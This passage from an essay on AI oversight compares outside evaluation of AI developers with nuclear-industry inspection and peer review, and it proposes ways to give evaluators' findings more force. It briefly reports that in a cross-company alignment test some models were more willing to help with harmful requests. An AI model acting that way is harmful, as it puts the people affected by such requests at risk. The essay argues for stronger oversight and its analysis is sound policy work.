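Resident inspectors therefore have more of all four kinds of independence than METR does at Anthropic, but they still miss things. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The commission was already concerned about cracks in such lids and had considered ordering the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. Its inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had played a large part in that decision.

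The nuclear power industry's peer review dates from 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island led power companies to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, the institute sends each plant a team that includes specialists from other companies. The institute then grades the plant and shares the grades privately with the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

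The institute can't close a plant, but it can embarrass executives in front of people whose opinions matter to them. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, called its members "hostages of each other", because the public would blame all of them for an accident at any one plant.

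An accident at one AI developer could hurt the others, much as an accident at one nuclear plant could hurt every nuclear operator. But most American power companies had local monopolies when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so an engineer visiting from another company could hardly take their customers. An Anthropic researcher who spent two weeks reading OpenAI's training records, by contrast, could bring back secrets worth billions of dollars. The nuclear reviews also worked alongside a regulator that could shut down a plant. They are confidential, which may make staff more candid but means the public has to trust the insiders.

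### Rivals testing each other

Developers have tried a form of peer review that doesn't require opening their records. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's models, with some safeguards switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) reports that Anthropic found none of the models egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than Claude models to help with harmful requests.

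Anthropic praised one rival model above its own and criticised three others, so the results don't look like simple marketing. The two companies knew that each would publish about the other, which may have encouraged fairness or mutual restraint. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's main reason for comparing findings was that "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful tests.

Rival AI developers have the scarce skills needed to test each other's models, and they don't depend on each other for money or future jobs, although their staff do change employers. So far they have tested only each other's released models. To cover unreleased models, each company could give its tests to a neutral outside evaluator, who would run them on the other company's models and publish the scores. The evaluator would need access to the models, but neither developer would see the other's, and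 an evaluator with a small staff could draw on the skills of both companies.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

Even a fully independent evaluator achieves little if the company ignores its findings. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. None of the embedded evaluators can stop a training run or a launch.

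Some outside evaluators can reach people who have the power to delay a launch. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes over access or redactions there. In 2024, OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay launches. The September letter calls for every developer to allow prompt, unfiltered contact between evaluators and the board. This is valuable because directors may otherwise hear about a disagreement only from the managers who want to release the model.

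There is little public evidence of what companies do with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic rewrote parts of its first sabotage report in response to METR's comments, but rewriting a report is a much smaller step than changing a model or postponing a launch. When developers have held models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, they have mostly cited their own tests.

Evaluators could improve the evidence with little effort by publishing each recommendation they make to developers and tracking whether the developer acts on it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't order anyone to make changes, does this with its own recommendations, and by its own count recipients have adopted more than 80% of them. METR has already recommended a finer answer scale for Anthropic's staff survey, for example, and anyone who sees the next questionnaire could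 check whether the company adopted it.
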